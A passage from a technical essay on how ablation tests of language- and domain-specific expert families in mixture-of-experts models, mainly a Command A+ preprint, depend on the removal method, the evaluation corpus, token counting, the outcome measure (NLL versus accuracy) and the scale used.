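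A single list also dilutes the family with experts that don't specialise in it. Suppose the expert numbered 30 has a lift of 4 for Arabic in three layers and a lift of 1 in the other 29. Its average lift is $(3 \times 4 + 29 \times 1)/32 = 1.28$, which might be enough to put it on the Arabic list. Blocking it in every layer would remove three Arabic specialists and 29 experts with no preference for Arabic. That would weaken the on-target effect and add off-target damage. Arabic passed the test despite this dilution, but some of the other five families may have failed because of it.

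The harm from removing a group of experts also depends on the layer. Bandarkar and colleagues found that languages largely share experts in the middle layers, while routing for other languages differs most from routing for English in the early and late layers. Deactivating experts that specialise in non-English languages did little harm in the middle layers but caused a large drop in performance in the outer layers. The pattern was reversed for experts in mathematics or medicine. The researchers give no figures for these exploratory runs, so the size of the effects is unknown.

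If Command A+ follows the same pattern, blocking a language family's experts in the middle layers would mostly remove experts that other languages also use. A better test would use a separate list of experts for each layer, or remove experts only in the layers where specialists are common. Others could make such lists from the released routing atlas, but they would have to rerun the ablations to find out whether the verdicts change.

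### What takes the place of the missing experts

Researchers can disable an expert in several ways, which differ in what replaces the expert's output. In the toy layer from the introduction, the router picks experts 2 and 5 for a token, and expert 7 ranks third. The table shows the layer's output after removing expert 2 in four ways. The last column gives one number from the output vector, based on invented values. Expert 2 contributes 5.0 on this token, 4.8 on an average token and 4.5 on another token $x'$, while expert 5 contributes 1.0 and expert 7 contributes 4.0.

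| Way of removing expert 2 | Output of the layer | One number in the output |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact layer) | $0.73\,E_2(x) + 0.27\,E_5(x)$ | 3.9 |
| Block it at the router | $0.60\,E_5(x) + 0.40\,E_7(x)$ | 2.2 |
| Set its output to zero | $0.27\,E_5(x)$ | 0.3 |
| Replace its output with its average | $0.73\,\bar{E}_2 + 0.27\,E_5(x)$ | 3.8 |
| Replace its output with that on another text | $0.73\,E_2(x') + 0.27\,E_5(x)$ | 3.6 |

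Blocking experts at the router lets other experts take their place, much as pruning does. Zeroing the experts' output, as Engmann and colleagues do, provides no replacement. The remaining experts keep their old weights, so the layer adds less than usual to the token's vector, and later layers may receive a kind of input that did not occur in training. Some of the resulting damage comes from this unfamiliar input, and zeroing almost anything of that size would cause it.

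Zeroing is especially misleading for a component whose output is large and nearly constant. Expert 2 contributes about 5 whatever the text, and later layers have adapted to that constant. Setting the expert's output to zero removes both the constant and the small part that varies, so the model may fail on everything. Replacing the output with its average keeps the constant and removes only the variation.

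A researcher could mistake such components for a module. Suppose she looks for language units by picking the neurons whose activity differs most between real sentences and lists of nonsense words. Neurons with very large outputs tend to show large differences too, so she may pick several of them, while random groups will rarely include any. When she zeroes her group, the model's language collapses, and when she zeroes random groups, little changes. She may have removed a language network, but the result could equally come from removing a few large constants. To help tell these explanations apart, she could replace each neuron's output with its average instead of zero, or compare her group with random neurons that have similarly large outputs.

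The effect of replacing an expert's output can depend on which text the replacement comes from. If a researcher replaces an expert's output on an Arabic passage with its average over other Arabic passages, the replacement keeps the information that the text is Arabic and loses only the details of the passage. If the average covers many languages, the information that the text is Arabic is mostly lost too. The on-target effect could therefore be small with the Arabic average and large with the multilingual one.

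Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* how much such choices matter in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. They re-examined a circuit, meaning a set of components and connections that researchers believe carries out one task, in this case finishing a sentence about two people with the name of the one who receives something. Researchers test the circuit by ablating everything outside it and calculating how much of the full model's preference for the right name remains.

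The team that discovered the circuit had reported a score of 87%. Miller and colleagues changed one detail of the test at a time. Replacing outputs with those from another sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components gave much higher scores, and some versions of the test gave scores above 100% or below zero. Averaging over sentences before calculating the percentage gave a lower score than calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging.

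Miller and colleagues argue that no single removal method is the right one. They use tiny models compiled from known programs, so how each model works is already known. One model computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. A connection inside it carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing the signal with one from another input therefore changes nothing, and by that test the connection isn't part of the circuit. It does count as part of the circuit when the test is to zero the signal, because zeroing destroys the position information. Both results are correct, because only the zeroing test treats keeping track of position as part of the task.

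Removing an expert from a mixture-of-experts model alters the vectors that later routers receive. Those routers may then pick different experts, so the total damage includes the effects of rerouting. Lu and colleagues exclude these effects by keeping the routing fixed. They first disrupt the model's recall by adding noise to the words that name the subject of a fact, then restore the contribution of individual experts to see whether the model recalls the fact again. Fixed routing helps to isolate what one expert contributes, but free routing is more realistic for predicting the effects of pruning, since the pruned model will reroute too.

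### Backup experts

Ablation can also miss components that contribute. Suppose either of two experts is enough to carry out a step in arithmetic, and the model normally uses both. Removing either one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters, even though removing both breaks the step. Salomone and colleagues cite a 2024 warning by Aaron Mueller that ablation has low recall when a model is redundant, meaning that it misses many causes. Blocking at the router is particularly prone to this, because the router automatically selects the next-ranked expert instead.

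Engmann and colleagues tested redundancy within single layers of OLMoE by zeroing up to seven of the eight active experts in one layer at a time. In the five layers they tested from the first ten, the average loss rose by at most 0.083 nats. In the last layer it rose by 0.431 nats, but the increase was very uneven across tokens. The median rise was below 0.02 nats, while the loss at the worst 5% of positions rose by 2.6 nats or more.

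A family can therefore fail an ablation test because the model has backups for it elsewhere. The other layers were intact here and could compensate, so the result doesn't show that a model could lose most of its experts in every layer at once. Backups may also be why removing the code family in Command A+ didn't change accuracy on the programming exercises, although 60 exercises are too few to rule out a modest loss.

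Backups can also create a false module. A family might contribute equally to Arabic and English in an intact model that has many spare experts for English but few for Arabic. Removing the family might raise NLL by 1.2 nats on Arabic and 0.2 on English. The selectivity ratio would then be 0.17, well under the one-third bar, so the family would wrongly count as an Arabic module.

Such an imbalance is plausible. Bandarkar and colleagues found that tokens within a non-English passage tend to go to the same few experts, especially in the last layers, while English tokens spread over more. They attribute this to training mostly on English while pushing the router to use all its experts. Cohere trained Command A+ on 48 languages, so the imbalance may be smaller there, but nobody appears to have checked. This could be tested by blocking the Arabic family together with increasing numbers of the experts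 that take over its English tokens. If the loss on English stayed small, backups would be a less likely explanation for the family's selectivity.

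## How the evaluation text changes the verdict

The verdict on the Spanish family in Command A+ seems to depend on the text. Salomone and colleagues found the family selective on the FLoRes-200 passages. On Wikipedia articles, removing the family raised NLL by 1.29 nats on Spanish and by 0.43 nats on Arabic, so the damage to Arabic was one third of the damage to Spanish, right at the threshold for selectivity.

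### How firm the Spanish reversal is

On Wikipedia the family passes the point rule by 0.002 and fails only the stricter interval rule. The preprint gives no effect sizes or confidence intervals for FLoRes-200, so the family might have failed the interval rule there too, and part of the reversal may come from the change of rule rather than text. When Salomone and colleagues reran the ablations at full precision, the family failed the point rule on Wikipedia by 0.015. If rounding the weights is enough to change the verdict, the family is too close to the threshold for either verdict to be very reliable.

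The reason Arabic suffered is also unclear. Salomone and colleagues write in their results that they did not isolate the cause, but in their discussion they attribute the damage to experts that the Spanish and Arabic families share. The two shared experts, 30 and 86, are the same on both corpora, so sharing could explain the difference between the corpora only if Arabic Wikipedia articles rely on those experts more than the Arabic FLoRes-200 passages do.

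General damage is a simpler explanation. The two families share no more experts than expected by chance, and the 0.43 nats from removing the Spanish family is well inside the null band of 0.64 for Arabic. One could test the two explanations by removing experts 30 and 86 alone, then the family's other 14 experts alone, and scoring Arabic on both corpora each time.

Circular selection could also have affected the result. The preprint describes the text used for the routing atlas only as a labelled probe corpus. If that corpus included FLoRes-200 passages, the family would tend to look better on those passages.

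So Spanish is a shaky example, but there are several ways in which a change of text could produce a real reversal.

### Script and language

The Command A+ study scores four languages, and only Arabic is written in Arabic script. The results would therefore look the same whether the study's Arabic family specialises in the script, the language or both.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, separated script from language in four models without experts. They listed the neurons that are active mostly on one language, then romanised the same sentences (converted them into Latin letters) and drew up the lists again. The overlap between the original and romanised lists for a language was typically below 0.3, whereas the lists would largely agree if the neurons responded to the language itself. The romanised lists had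 close to zero overlap with the English list, so the models weren't just treating romanised text as English. Even stripping the accents from romanised Hindi produced a mostly different list.

Shuffling the words within each sentence had a much smaller effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese and Thai, the overlap between the neurons identified from the original and shuffled text often exceeded 0.7. Shuffling destroys the grammar but keeps the script and vocabulary, so these neurons seem to respond mainly to script and vocabulary.

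Routing in mixture-of-experts models may depend less on script. Bandarkar and colleagues found that romanised Arabic and standard Arabic were routed much more similarly than pairs of unrelated languages, even in the middle layers. The two findings are compatible, because Bandarkar and colleagues compared routing across all experts, while Verma and colleagues looked only at the most language-specific neurons. A model could treat both spellings alike in most of its components and differently in the few most selective ones. A family chosen by lift consists of the most selective experts, so Verma and colleagues' finding about script is probably more relevant to the Arabic family.

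A researcher could test whether the Arabic family specialises in the language or the script by removing it and also scoring the model on romanised Arabic and on Persian, an unrelated language written in a version of the Arabic script. Damage to romanised Arabic but not Persian would suggest that the family specialises in the language, while the opposite pattern would suggest the script. Romanised text is rarer and the intact model may already handle it badly, so the comparison should use the rise in NLL after removal rather than its level.

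*MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), a small-scale setup for studying whether routers learn to specialise, uses the same effect. It takes Wikipedia text in languages with different scripts to make the domains as easy as possible to separate. This makes sense for checking that a router can specialise at all, but a modularity test that uses such languages is easy to pass.

### Experts that close brackets

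Mathematics has a similar problem with notation. Authors usually write formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting system in which a fraction or a bold letter requires commands and braces that have little to do with mathematical reasoning. An expert that handles those symbols will receive a lot of mathematical text.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that many experts have jobs of about this size. They studied hundreds of experts in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. For each expert, they collected the snippets of text on which it contributed most, measured as the router's weight times the length of the expert's output vector. They gave another language model 20 of these snippets and the words that the expert made more likely, and asked it to describe the expert's role in a sentence.

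Herbst and colleagues then checked the description by giving it to a second language model with 20 new snippets. The expert had been highly active on ten of them, and the other ten came from other experts in the same layer. The model had to say which snippets fitted the description. They summarise its answers with the F1 score, which falls when the model accepts wrong snippets or misses right ones. A perfect score is 1, and most experts scored above 0.8.

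Expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE, for example, has a perfect specialisation score of 1. Its description includes "Closes LaTeX mathematical environments by predicting closing braces". To measure specialisation, Herbst and colleagues sorted the model's vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens and compared the expert's share of each cluster with the layer's average. The score runs from 0 (same as the average) to 1 (no overlap with it).

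| Number of clusters | Tokens the expert receives | Tokens the expert promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.136 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.294 |
| 5,000 | 0.065 | 0.349 |

The expert receives a fairly ordinary mix of tokens but promotes an unusual few. The difference shows only with fine clusters, because a broad category like "science" would hide one as small as closing brackets.

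It is less certain that the model needs these experts, because Herbst and colleagues didn't remove them. They wrote test sentences for 30 OLMoE experts and calculated how much each expert contributed to the predicted word. In most cases the expert ranked first or among the top eight in its layer. But OLMoE uses eight experts per token, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router picked the expert. The control is more informative. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time.

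If such experts do matter, they could mislead an ablation test. A researcher might pick a mathematics family using text full of formulas and end up including several bracket closers. Removing the family would then raise NLL on mathematical text but not on history or conversation, which contain no LaTeX. The family would pass as a mathematics module even if the model could still do mathematics. Salomone and colleagues scored mathematics on text from MATH-500, whose problems are in LaTeX, so their mathematics result is open to this doubt.

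Herbst and colleagues also describe a case where the genre of a few text snippets made an expert's function look narrower than it was. The language model described expert 76 in layer 24 of Qwen3-30B-A3B as handling connecting words in philosophical, legal or logical propositions, but this description scored only 0.30. The expert was active on explanations and causal reasoning of all kinds, including in technical and business text. A few striking snippets about Socrates and Murphy's law had misled the language model. An ablation that scored only philosophy and, say, recipes could lead to the same error.

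### Crossing subject with notation

Experimenters can separate two properties that usually occur together by writing text in which they occur apart. For mathematics, this takes four kinds of text: mathematics in LaTeX, mathematics in words ("the square of the longest side equals..."), history in words, and history with its dates, figures and names set in LaTeX. This is called a crossed design, because every subject appears in every notation.

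The rises in NLL below, in nats, are invented.

| Family removed | Mathematics, LaTeX | Mathematics, words | History, LaTeX | History, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

An ordinary test would use only the first and last columns, since mathematics text is usually written in LaTeX and history text isn't. All three families would then have an on-target effect of 0.60, an off-target effect of 0.06 and a selectivity ratio of 0.10, so all three would easily pass as mathematics modules.

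The middle columns distinguish the two families. The effect of subject is the average of the two mathematics cells minus the average of the two history cells, which for family A is $0.56 - 0.08 = 0.48$ nats. The effect of notation is the average of the two LaTeX cells minus the average of the two word cells, which is $0.35 - 0.29 = 0.06$ nats. Family A therefore serves mathematics. For family B, the effect of subject is 0.06 nats and the effect of notation is 0.48 nats, so it serves notation.

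Family C has an effect of 0.27 for both subject and notation, but neither number describes it well, because ablating it does nearly all of its damage on text that combines the two. The effect of notation differs between the subjects by $(0.60 - 0.08) - (0.08 - 0.06) = 0.50$, compared with 0.04 for families A and B. Family C might consist of experts that process equations. Calling it a mathematics module would mislead someone who wants to know whether the model can still solve a problem stated in plain English.

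History in LaTeX is odd text, and a model may respond to the oddness itself. Ordinary documents can help, such as the LaTeX source of a history thesis or a popular book that explains mathematics without formulas. They match less closely but are more like what the model saw in training.

In *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) varied form and meaning separately. One experiment used 1,000 pairs of sentences that shared a word. In some pairs the word had the same meaning in both sentences, and in others its meaning differed, as "carry" does between carrying camping gear and sound that carries over water. A second experiment changed one word in a sentence, replacing "glorious" with either "splendid", which means the same there, or "notable", which doesn't.

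They measured how many experts the two versions shared and corrected for chance. With $k$ active experts out of $N$, two random choices share $k^2/N$ on average, so the score for $o$ shared experts is

$$\frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

In Mixtral, $k = 2$ and $N = 8$, so two random selections would share half an expert on average, and sharing one expert scores $0.5/1.5 = 0.33$. In all six models, the overlap score was reliably higher when the meaning stayed the same, but only by a few hundredths. Surface form therefore doesn't fully explain routing, since meaning affects it even when the word is the same. But the experiment didn't ablate any experts, so it doesn't show whether those that respond to meaning are necessary for anything.

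### Topic, format and translation

The name of a corpus can be a poor guide to what it contains. *RouterInterp* (2026) compared each subset's share of an expert's tokens with its share of the whole of the Pile, a large training collection with subsets such as GitHub and ArXiv. This is the same quantity as lift. Most values were close to 1 or below it. This could mean that experts don't specialise, but *RouterInterp* favours the explanation that each expert handles many tiny domains spread across all the subsets. For example, an expert for lists of numbers would be used in code, papers and news, so its lift for any one subset would not be high.

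The format of a task also affects which neurons rank highest. Zhou and colleagues ranked individual neurons by their contribution and compared multiple-choice questions with free-form generation on similar content. Two multiple-choice samples shared 67% of their top neurons and two generation samples shared 61%, but samples in different formats shared only 35%. A researcher who finds a medicine family with multiple-choice questions and scores it on medical essays is therefore making a much larger change than drawing a new sample of documents in the same format.

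When they restricted the comparison to token types that occur in every domain, most of the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap remained, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain why different domains use different neurons.

FLoRes-200 and Wikipedia differ in topic and in how the text was produced. FLoRes-200 is parallel text, with the same passages in every language, so differences in topic can't explain why removing a family hurts one language more than another. Topic could explain such a difference when Wikipedia articles are sampled separately in each language. For example, the Arabic sample might contain many biographies of foreign footballers, with their names repeated in Latin letters. Removing the Spanish family could harm the model's predictions for those names, which would count as damage to Arabic. Scoring only the tokens in Arabic script would show whether something like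 this happened.

But translators tend to stay close to the wording and order of the original, so a passage translated from English into Spanish may resemble English more than one written in Spanish would. Parallel text is also not neutral in subject or style, as Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge about FLoRes-200.

If the two corpora disagree, articles that native speakers wrote on the same list of subjects in each language would help to explain why. If ablating the Spanish family harmed Arabic on unmatched articles but not on these matched ones, the likely cause would be the difference in topics. If it harmed Arabic on both kinds of article but not on translated text, the cause would more likely be the translation.

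### Counting damage per token

Salomone and colleagues report damage per token, but the amount of text in a token varies by language. A sentence may take 20 tokens in one language and its translation 30 in another. If removing a family raises the total NLL of each sentence by 12 nats, the rise is 0.60 nats per token in the first language and 0.40 in the second. The second language then looks less affected, even though the damage to the whole sentence is equal.

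This can change the verdict for a family near the threshold. Suppose that Arabic needs 20% more tokens than Spanish for the same content. If damage is counted per sentence, the Spanish family's selectivity ratio becomes $0.43 \times 1.2 / 1.29 = 0.40$, and the family clearly fails. If Arabic needs 20% fewer tokens, the ratio becomes 0.27 and the family clearly passes. Parallel text solves this problem because one can compare the total damage over each passage. With other text, damage per character is a possible substitute, though characters also carry different amounts of information in different scripts.

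The same tokenizer is used for both corpora, so it can explain a difference between them only if it splits words more finely in one kind of text than in the other. Rare names and technical terms usually break into more tokens than common words, so an encyclopedia article may well have more tokens per word than simpler prose.

The average also depends on whether every token or every document counts equally. If removing a family raises the loss by 0.2 nats per token on each of nine short articles and by 1.0 on one article ten times as long, the average increase is 0.28 nats over documents but 0.62 over tokens. The token average is higher because the long article supplies more than half of the tokens.

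### Which tokens to score

An average over all tokens can also hide damage that falls on only a few. *MoE Routing Testbed* points out that digits, punctuation and names appear in every language. It separates these generic tokens from language-specific ones with a classifier that guesses the language from the token and was right 79% of the time on test data. In an ablation test, a text with many generic tokens would dilute the on-target effect of a language family and so raise its selectivity ratio.

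An older study, *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (Chien, Zhang and Honey, 2020), found that the comparison with random groups can change sign depending on the tokens. Chien, Zhang and Honey examined an LSTM, a type of network that reads text one word at a time and was common before today's language models. They measured how long each unit retained information about earlier words. Among the units with long memories, they used connections to identify nine "controllers", which strongly influence other units, and ten "integrators", which have the longest memories.

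They silenced each group and measured the drop in the probability of the correct word, then compared it with the drop from silencing the same number of random units in the same 650-unit layer. They used 100 batches of Wikipedia text, each 1,000 tokens long. The table shows the differences as Cohen's $d$, with the spread taken across batches.

| Group silenced | All tokens | Last word of each sentence |
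|---|---|---|
| Controllers | more harm than random ($d = -4.85$) | less harm than random ($d = 0.67$) |
| Integrators | less harm than random ($d = 2.50$) | more harm than random ($d = -0.34$) |

The integrators seem less important than random units when the test covers all tokens, but more important at the ends of sentences, where the network can draw on the most context. Chien and colleagues had predicted this from the integrators' long memories, which makes it more credible than a pattern found by searching. But they call the ablation preliminary, and the integrators' result at sentence ends is statistically modest ($p = 0.017$) and less clear than the controllers' reversal.

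If sentences average 25 tokens, only about one token in 25 is the last word of a sentence, so an effect confined to those words barely changes the overall average. They have more weight in a corpus of short sentences. Two researchers could therefore disagree about a group simply because one scored news headlines and the other scored novels.

### Why more documents are not more corpora

The psychologist Herbert Clark described the underlying statistical problem in 1973, in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Researchers in his field would compare, for example, how quickly people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and then draw conclusions about nouns and verbs in general. Their statistical tests allowed for differences between people but not between words. Clark argued that the tests had to treat the words, like the people, as a sample.

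In ablation tests, the corpus is a sample in the same sense. Suppose that a researcher scores a family on $C$ corpora with $n$ documents each. The true effect varies from corpus to corpus with standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and within a corpus it varies from document to document with standard deviation $\sigma_d$. The standard error of the average effect, as an estimate for text of this general kind, is

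$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_c^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{Cn}}$$

Adding documents from the same corpora reduces only the error from variation between documents. Suppose the standard deviation is $\sigma_c = 0.2$ nats between corpora and $\sigma_d = 0.5$ nats between documents within a corpus. With 800 documents from one corpus, the standard error is 0.20 nats, almost all of it from the choice of corpus. With 800 documents split evenly across eight corpora, it is 0.07 nats.

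A researcher with one corpus can't estimate the first term. Resampling the 800 documents would give a standard error of about 0.02, which is correct for other documents from the same source but far too small for other sources. The narrow interval for Spanish in Command A+, from 1.23 to 1.36 nats, likewise applies only to other Wikipedia articles.

If a family is clearly selective on one corpus and clearly not on another, its selectivity depends on the text. Two corpora are therefore enough to refute a claim that a family is selective in general, but they are much less useful for supporting one. Suppose that a family's effect is 1.3 nats on one corpus and 1.1 on the other. The average is 1.2, but the usual 95% interval for the average across corpora runs from about −0.1 to 2.5, because two values give a very poor estimate of how much the effect varies between corpora. The Arabic family succeeds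 on both FLoRes-200 and Wikipedia, so its verdict is unlikely to be a quirk of one of them. But both consist of edited, informative prose, so the result is little evidence of how the family would do on chat messages, dialect or poetry.

Some properties carry over between quite different texts. Chien and colleagues measured how long each LSTM unit retained information on an English translation of *Anna Karenina* and again on Wikipedia, and the two sets of measurements had a correlation of 0.82. This suggests that changing the corpus need not change every result, although the measurements were of how units behave, not of the damage from removing them.

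Researchers with several corpora can test generality by holding out whole sources. They choose the family on all the sources but one, score the damage on the one they left out, and repeat this until they have left out each source once. A random split is a weaker check. Zhou and colleagues split a mixture of datasets in half, so the overlap they found within a domain might be lower for a new source.

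Within a corpus, one should resample whole documents, because tokens from the same article share a topic and an author and so are not independent. With 100 documents of 500 tokens, $\sigma_d = 0.5$ and a further standard deviation of 3 nats between tokens in the same document, resampling single tokens would give a standard error of about 0.014 nats, when the correct figure is about 0.052, nearly four times as large. Salomone and colleagues resampled whole items, which avoids the problem as long as no two items come from the same article. With parallel text, each resample should use the same passages in every language, so that an unusually hard passage affects the on-target and off-target effects together.

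## How the outcome measure changes the verdict

After choosing the text, a researcher still has to decide what the model should do with it. Salomone and colleagues scored the same removals with several measures, and their conclusions about the mathematics and code families depended on which measure they used.

### What each measure asks of the model

An invented example problem is "A train travels 120 km in 1.5 hours. What is its average speed?" The reference solution is "120 / 1.5 = 80, so the average speed is 80 km/h."

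To measure accuracy, the researcher shows the model the problem, lets it write an answer and marks that answer right or wrong. The model has to set up the calculation, carry it out and state the result in a form the grader accepts. It continues from whatever it has already written, including any mistakes.

Problem-text NLL measures how well the model predicts the wording of the question. The model can score well by assigning high probability to "hours" after "1.5", without having to calculate the speed.

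To measure solution NLL, the researcher feeds the model the problem and then the reference solution, and records the probability the model gives each token in the solution. This is called teacher forcing, because the model always continues from the correct text, even if it would have written something else. A model that can't do the division gives a low probability to the first "80" but a high probability to the second, because the correct result is by then in its input.

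A single error can therefore make a whole answer incorrect but raise NLL very little. Suppose a written solution is 200 tokens long and any wrong token makes it incorrect. If removing a family raises the chance of error at each token from 0.1% to 0.3%, the share of correct solutions falls from 82% to 55%. If the probability of each reference token falls from 0.999 to 0.997, NLL rises by only 0.002 nats per token.

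The opposite can happen too, since NLL registers a loss of confidence that leaves the answer correct.

The main advantage of likelihood is precision. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared how widely a benchmark's scores spread across models (the signal) with how much one model's score fluctuates near the end of training (the noise). The accuracy of billion-parameter models on a set of science questions varied by 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 saved versions. They found that using a measure with a better signal-to-noise ratio, such as perplexity instead of accuracy, made comparisons between models more reliable. This is a good reason to use NLL in an ablation test if the claim is about something NLL measures.

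### The mathematics family

The table shows the effects that Salomone and colleagues report for the two families. The selectivity ratios are calculated from the rounded effects.

| Family removed | Measure | Effect on its own axis | Effect on another axis | Selectivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Accuracy | −0.16 | −0.11 (general) | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | Solution NLL | +0.37 | +0.08 (general) | 0.22 |
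| Code | Accuracy | 0.00 | none given | – |
| Code | Problem-text NLL | +1.29 | +0.62 (mathematics) | 0.48 |
| Code | Solution NLL | +0.49 | +0.17 (mathematics) | 0.35 |

The mathematics family comfortably passes the point rule on solution NLL but is far from selective on accuracy, where removing it harms general questions more than two thirds as much as it harms mathematics. Salomone and colleagues attribute the difference to computation they think mathematics and general reasoning share. In their view, the damage to general questions shows only when the model has to reason its way to an answer. Predicting a short reference answer may not require such reasoning.

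The explanation is plausible, but the accuracy figures are too imprecise to show that there is a difference to explain. A drop of 0.16 on MATH-500 is four questions out of 25, and a drop of 0.11 on MMLU-Pro is about nine out of 80. Given the MATH-500 drop, the one-third threshold allows a loss of four questions on MMLU-Pro, so the family fails by five multiple-choice questions.

The preprint reports only the net changes, and some answers may have changed from wrong to right. Suppose five mathematics answers changed from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, and that on MMLU-Pro 12 changed from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. The 95% intervals for the loss would then run from roughly zero to 34 percentage points in mathematics and from 2 to 20 points on MMLU-Pro. A true loss of 30 points in mathematics and 5 on MMLU-Pro would fit these results and make the family clearly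 selective.

MMLU-Pro is also an imperfect test of what ablating the family should leave intact, because it includes questions in mathematics, physics and engineering. Some of the nine lost questions may have been mathematical, and losing those would be evidence of on-target damage. A breakdown by subject would show how many were mathematical, although 80 questions spread over many subjects leave only a handful in each.

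Even so, blocking the 16 experts in the mathematics family lowers MMLU-Pro accuracy as much as blocking 32 of the model's most heavily used experts. But the preprint gives no null band for accuracy, so blocking 16 random experts might have lowered it just as much.

The disagreement also depends on the decision rule. Under the interval rule, the mathematics family fails on solution NLL too, so neither measure supports calling it a module.

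### The code family

Whether the code family of experts seems to matter depends on the measure. Removing it did not change the number of HumanEval exercises solved, which on its own would suggest that the model can do without these experts. But NLL on the problem text rose by 1.29 nats, a 3.6-fold increase in perplexity and the largest effect on problem text for any of the three capability families. NLL on the solutions rose by 0.49 nats, about six times the null band.

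The family fails the test for selectivity on every measure. The damage to mathematics is nearly half the damage to code on problem text, and just over a third on solutions. Accuracy shows no damage to the target domain, which selectivity requires.

Removing the family could, for several reasons, make code harder to predict without reducing the number of exercises the model solves. A HumanEval problem gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, so the model doesn't need to predict that text. Solution NLL is closer to the task, but most exercises have many correct solutions. After the removal, the model may be more likely to use different variable names or a different kind of loop, which makes the reference program less likely even if the model's own program works. The exercises are also short, so the intact model's program may have been probable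 enough that the model still writes it after the removal lowers its probability.

The test could also have missed a real loss of accuracy. If the model failed five exercises it had previously passed and passed five it had previously failed, the 95% interval for the net change would extend about 10 percentage points in either direction. Even if no results changed, the true rate of newly failed exercises could be as high as 5%. Salomone and colleagues accept that the test was too small, and they conclude only that the family processes code text and isn't selective.

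In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo, two models without experts. When they zeroed the neurons most specific to a language, perplexity on that language rose substantially. But Llama's accuracy on XNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, fell only slightly, from 80.5% to 79.8% in Vietnamese, from 75.0% to 74.4% in Hindi and from 70.0% to 68.5% in Urdu.

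Mondal and colleagues conclude that the rise in perplexity doesn't translate into worse task performance, but their results on XQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, are less clear. When they chose the neurons by how few languages activate them, Llama's share of exactly correct answers fell from 41% to 32% in Vietnamese, from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese. When they chose the neurons by a different method, the scores barely changed. The same neurons can therefore seem dispensable on a test with three possible answers but important on one where the model has to produce the answer.

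### How often likelihood and accuracy agree

NLL is often a good guide to performance, despite these examples. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) examines how shrinking mixture-of-experts models by removing or merging experts affects their performance on multilingual tasks. It ranks the shrunken models by perplexity and by task quality, then compares the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average tau was 0.70 for one version of perplexity and 0.80 for another, which means that the rankings agreed on 85% and 90% of pairs of models, respectively.

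*Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) gives a counterexample. It reduces the number of experts that process each token in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from eight to six, and varies how many experts' scores enter the denominator when the router's weights are calculated. Perplexity was best with eight scores in the denominator, while MMLU accuracy was best with 16. Compared with eight, using 16 raised MMLU accuracy by 1.10 points ($p = 0.021$) but worsened perplexity by 1.81%.

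The two results probably differ because the changes differ in size. Removing a large share of a model's experts damages almost everything, so any reasonable measure will rank a heavily pruned model below a lightly pruned one. Measures are more likely to disagree when two settings are nearly equal in quality. A selectivity test often depends on small effects, because a family passes only if the off-target damage is small. Measures that agree closely across pruned models may therefore still disagree about selectivity.

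Very few tokens can also account for an average NLL, as Engmann and colleagues found in the last layer of OLMoE. Accuracy will probably suffer if those tokens are the results of calculations, but it may not if they are line breaks or variable names.

### Equal damage on an unequal scale

Larger samples would make the accuracy figures more precise, but a loss of ten percentage points would still mean something different for a model that starts at 50% than for one that starts at 95%.

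One way to see this is to convert each success rate $p$ to log-odds, also called a logit:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A success rate of 50% has a logit of 0, and 95% has a logit of 2.94. Suppose the intact model scores 50% in mathematics and 95% in code, and removing a family lowers both logits by exactly 1. Mathematics falls to 26.9% and code to 87.5%. The losses are 23.1 and 7.5 percentage points, so the selectivity ratio is 0.325, and the family passes the one-third bar as a mathematics module. In log-odds, the two losses are equal, so the ratio is 1 and the family fails.

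The table shows the effect of a 1-logit loss from other starting points. The last column treats the percentage as the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.

| Before removal | After losing 1 logit | Loss of accuracy (points) | Rise in NLL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97.3% | 1.7 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 59.5% | 20.5 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 26.9% | 23.1 | 0.62 |
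| 10% | 3.9% | 6.1 | 0.93 |

Switching to NLL doesn't remove the distortion. For the same pair of axes, the ratio is $0.08/0.62 = 0.13$, so the family looks even more selective than by accuracy. At the bottom of the table, a model that starts at 10% loses only six points of accuracy, but its NLL rises more than in any other row. When two axes start at very different levels, accuracy and NLL can therefore give opposite verdicts, even with perfect data.

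Log-odds are a natural scale for a choice between two answers because they equal the difference between the model's scores for those answers. But equal changes in that difference need not mean equal losses of capability, so log-odds are not necessarily more correct than other scales.

### Interactions that a change of scale removes

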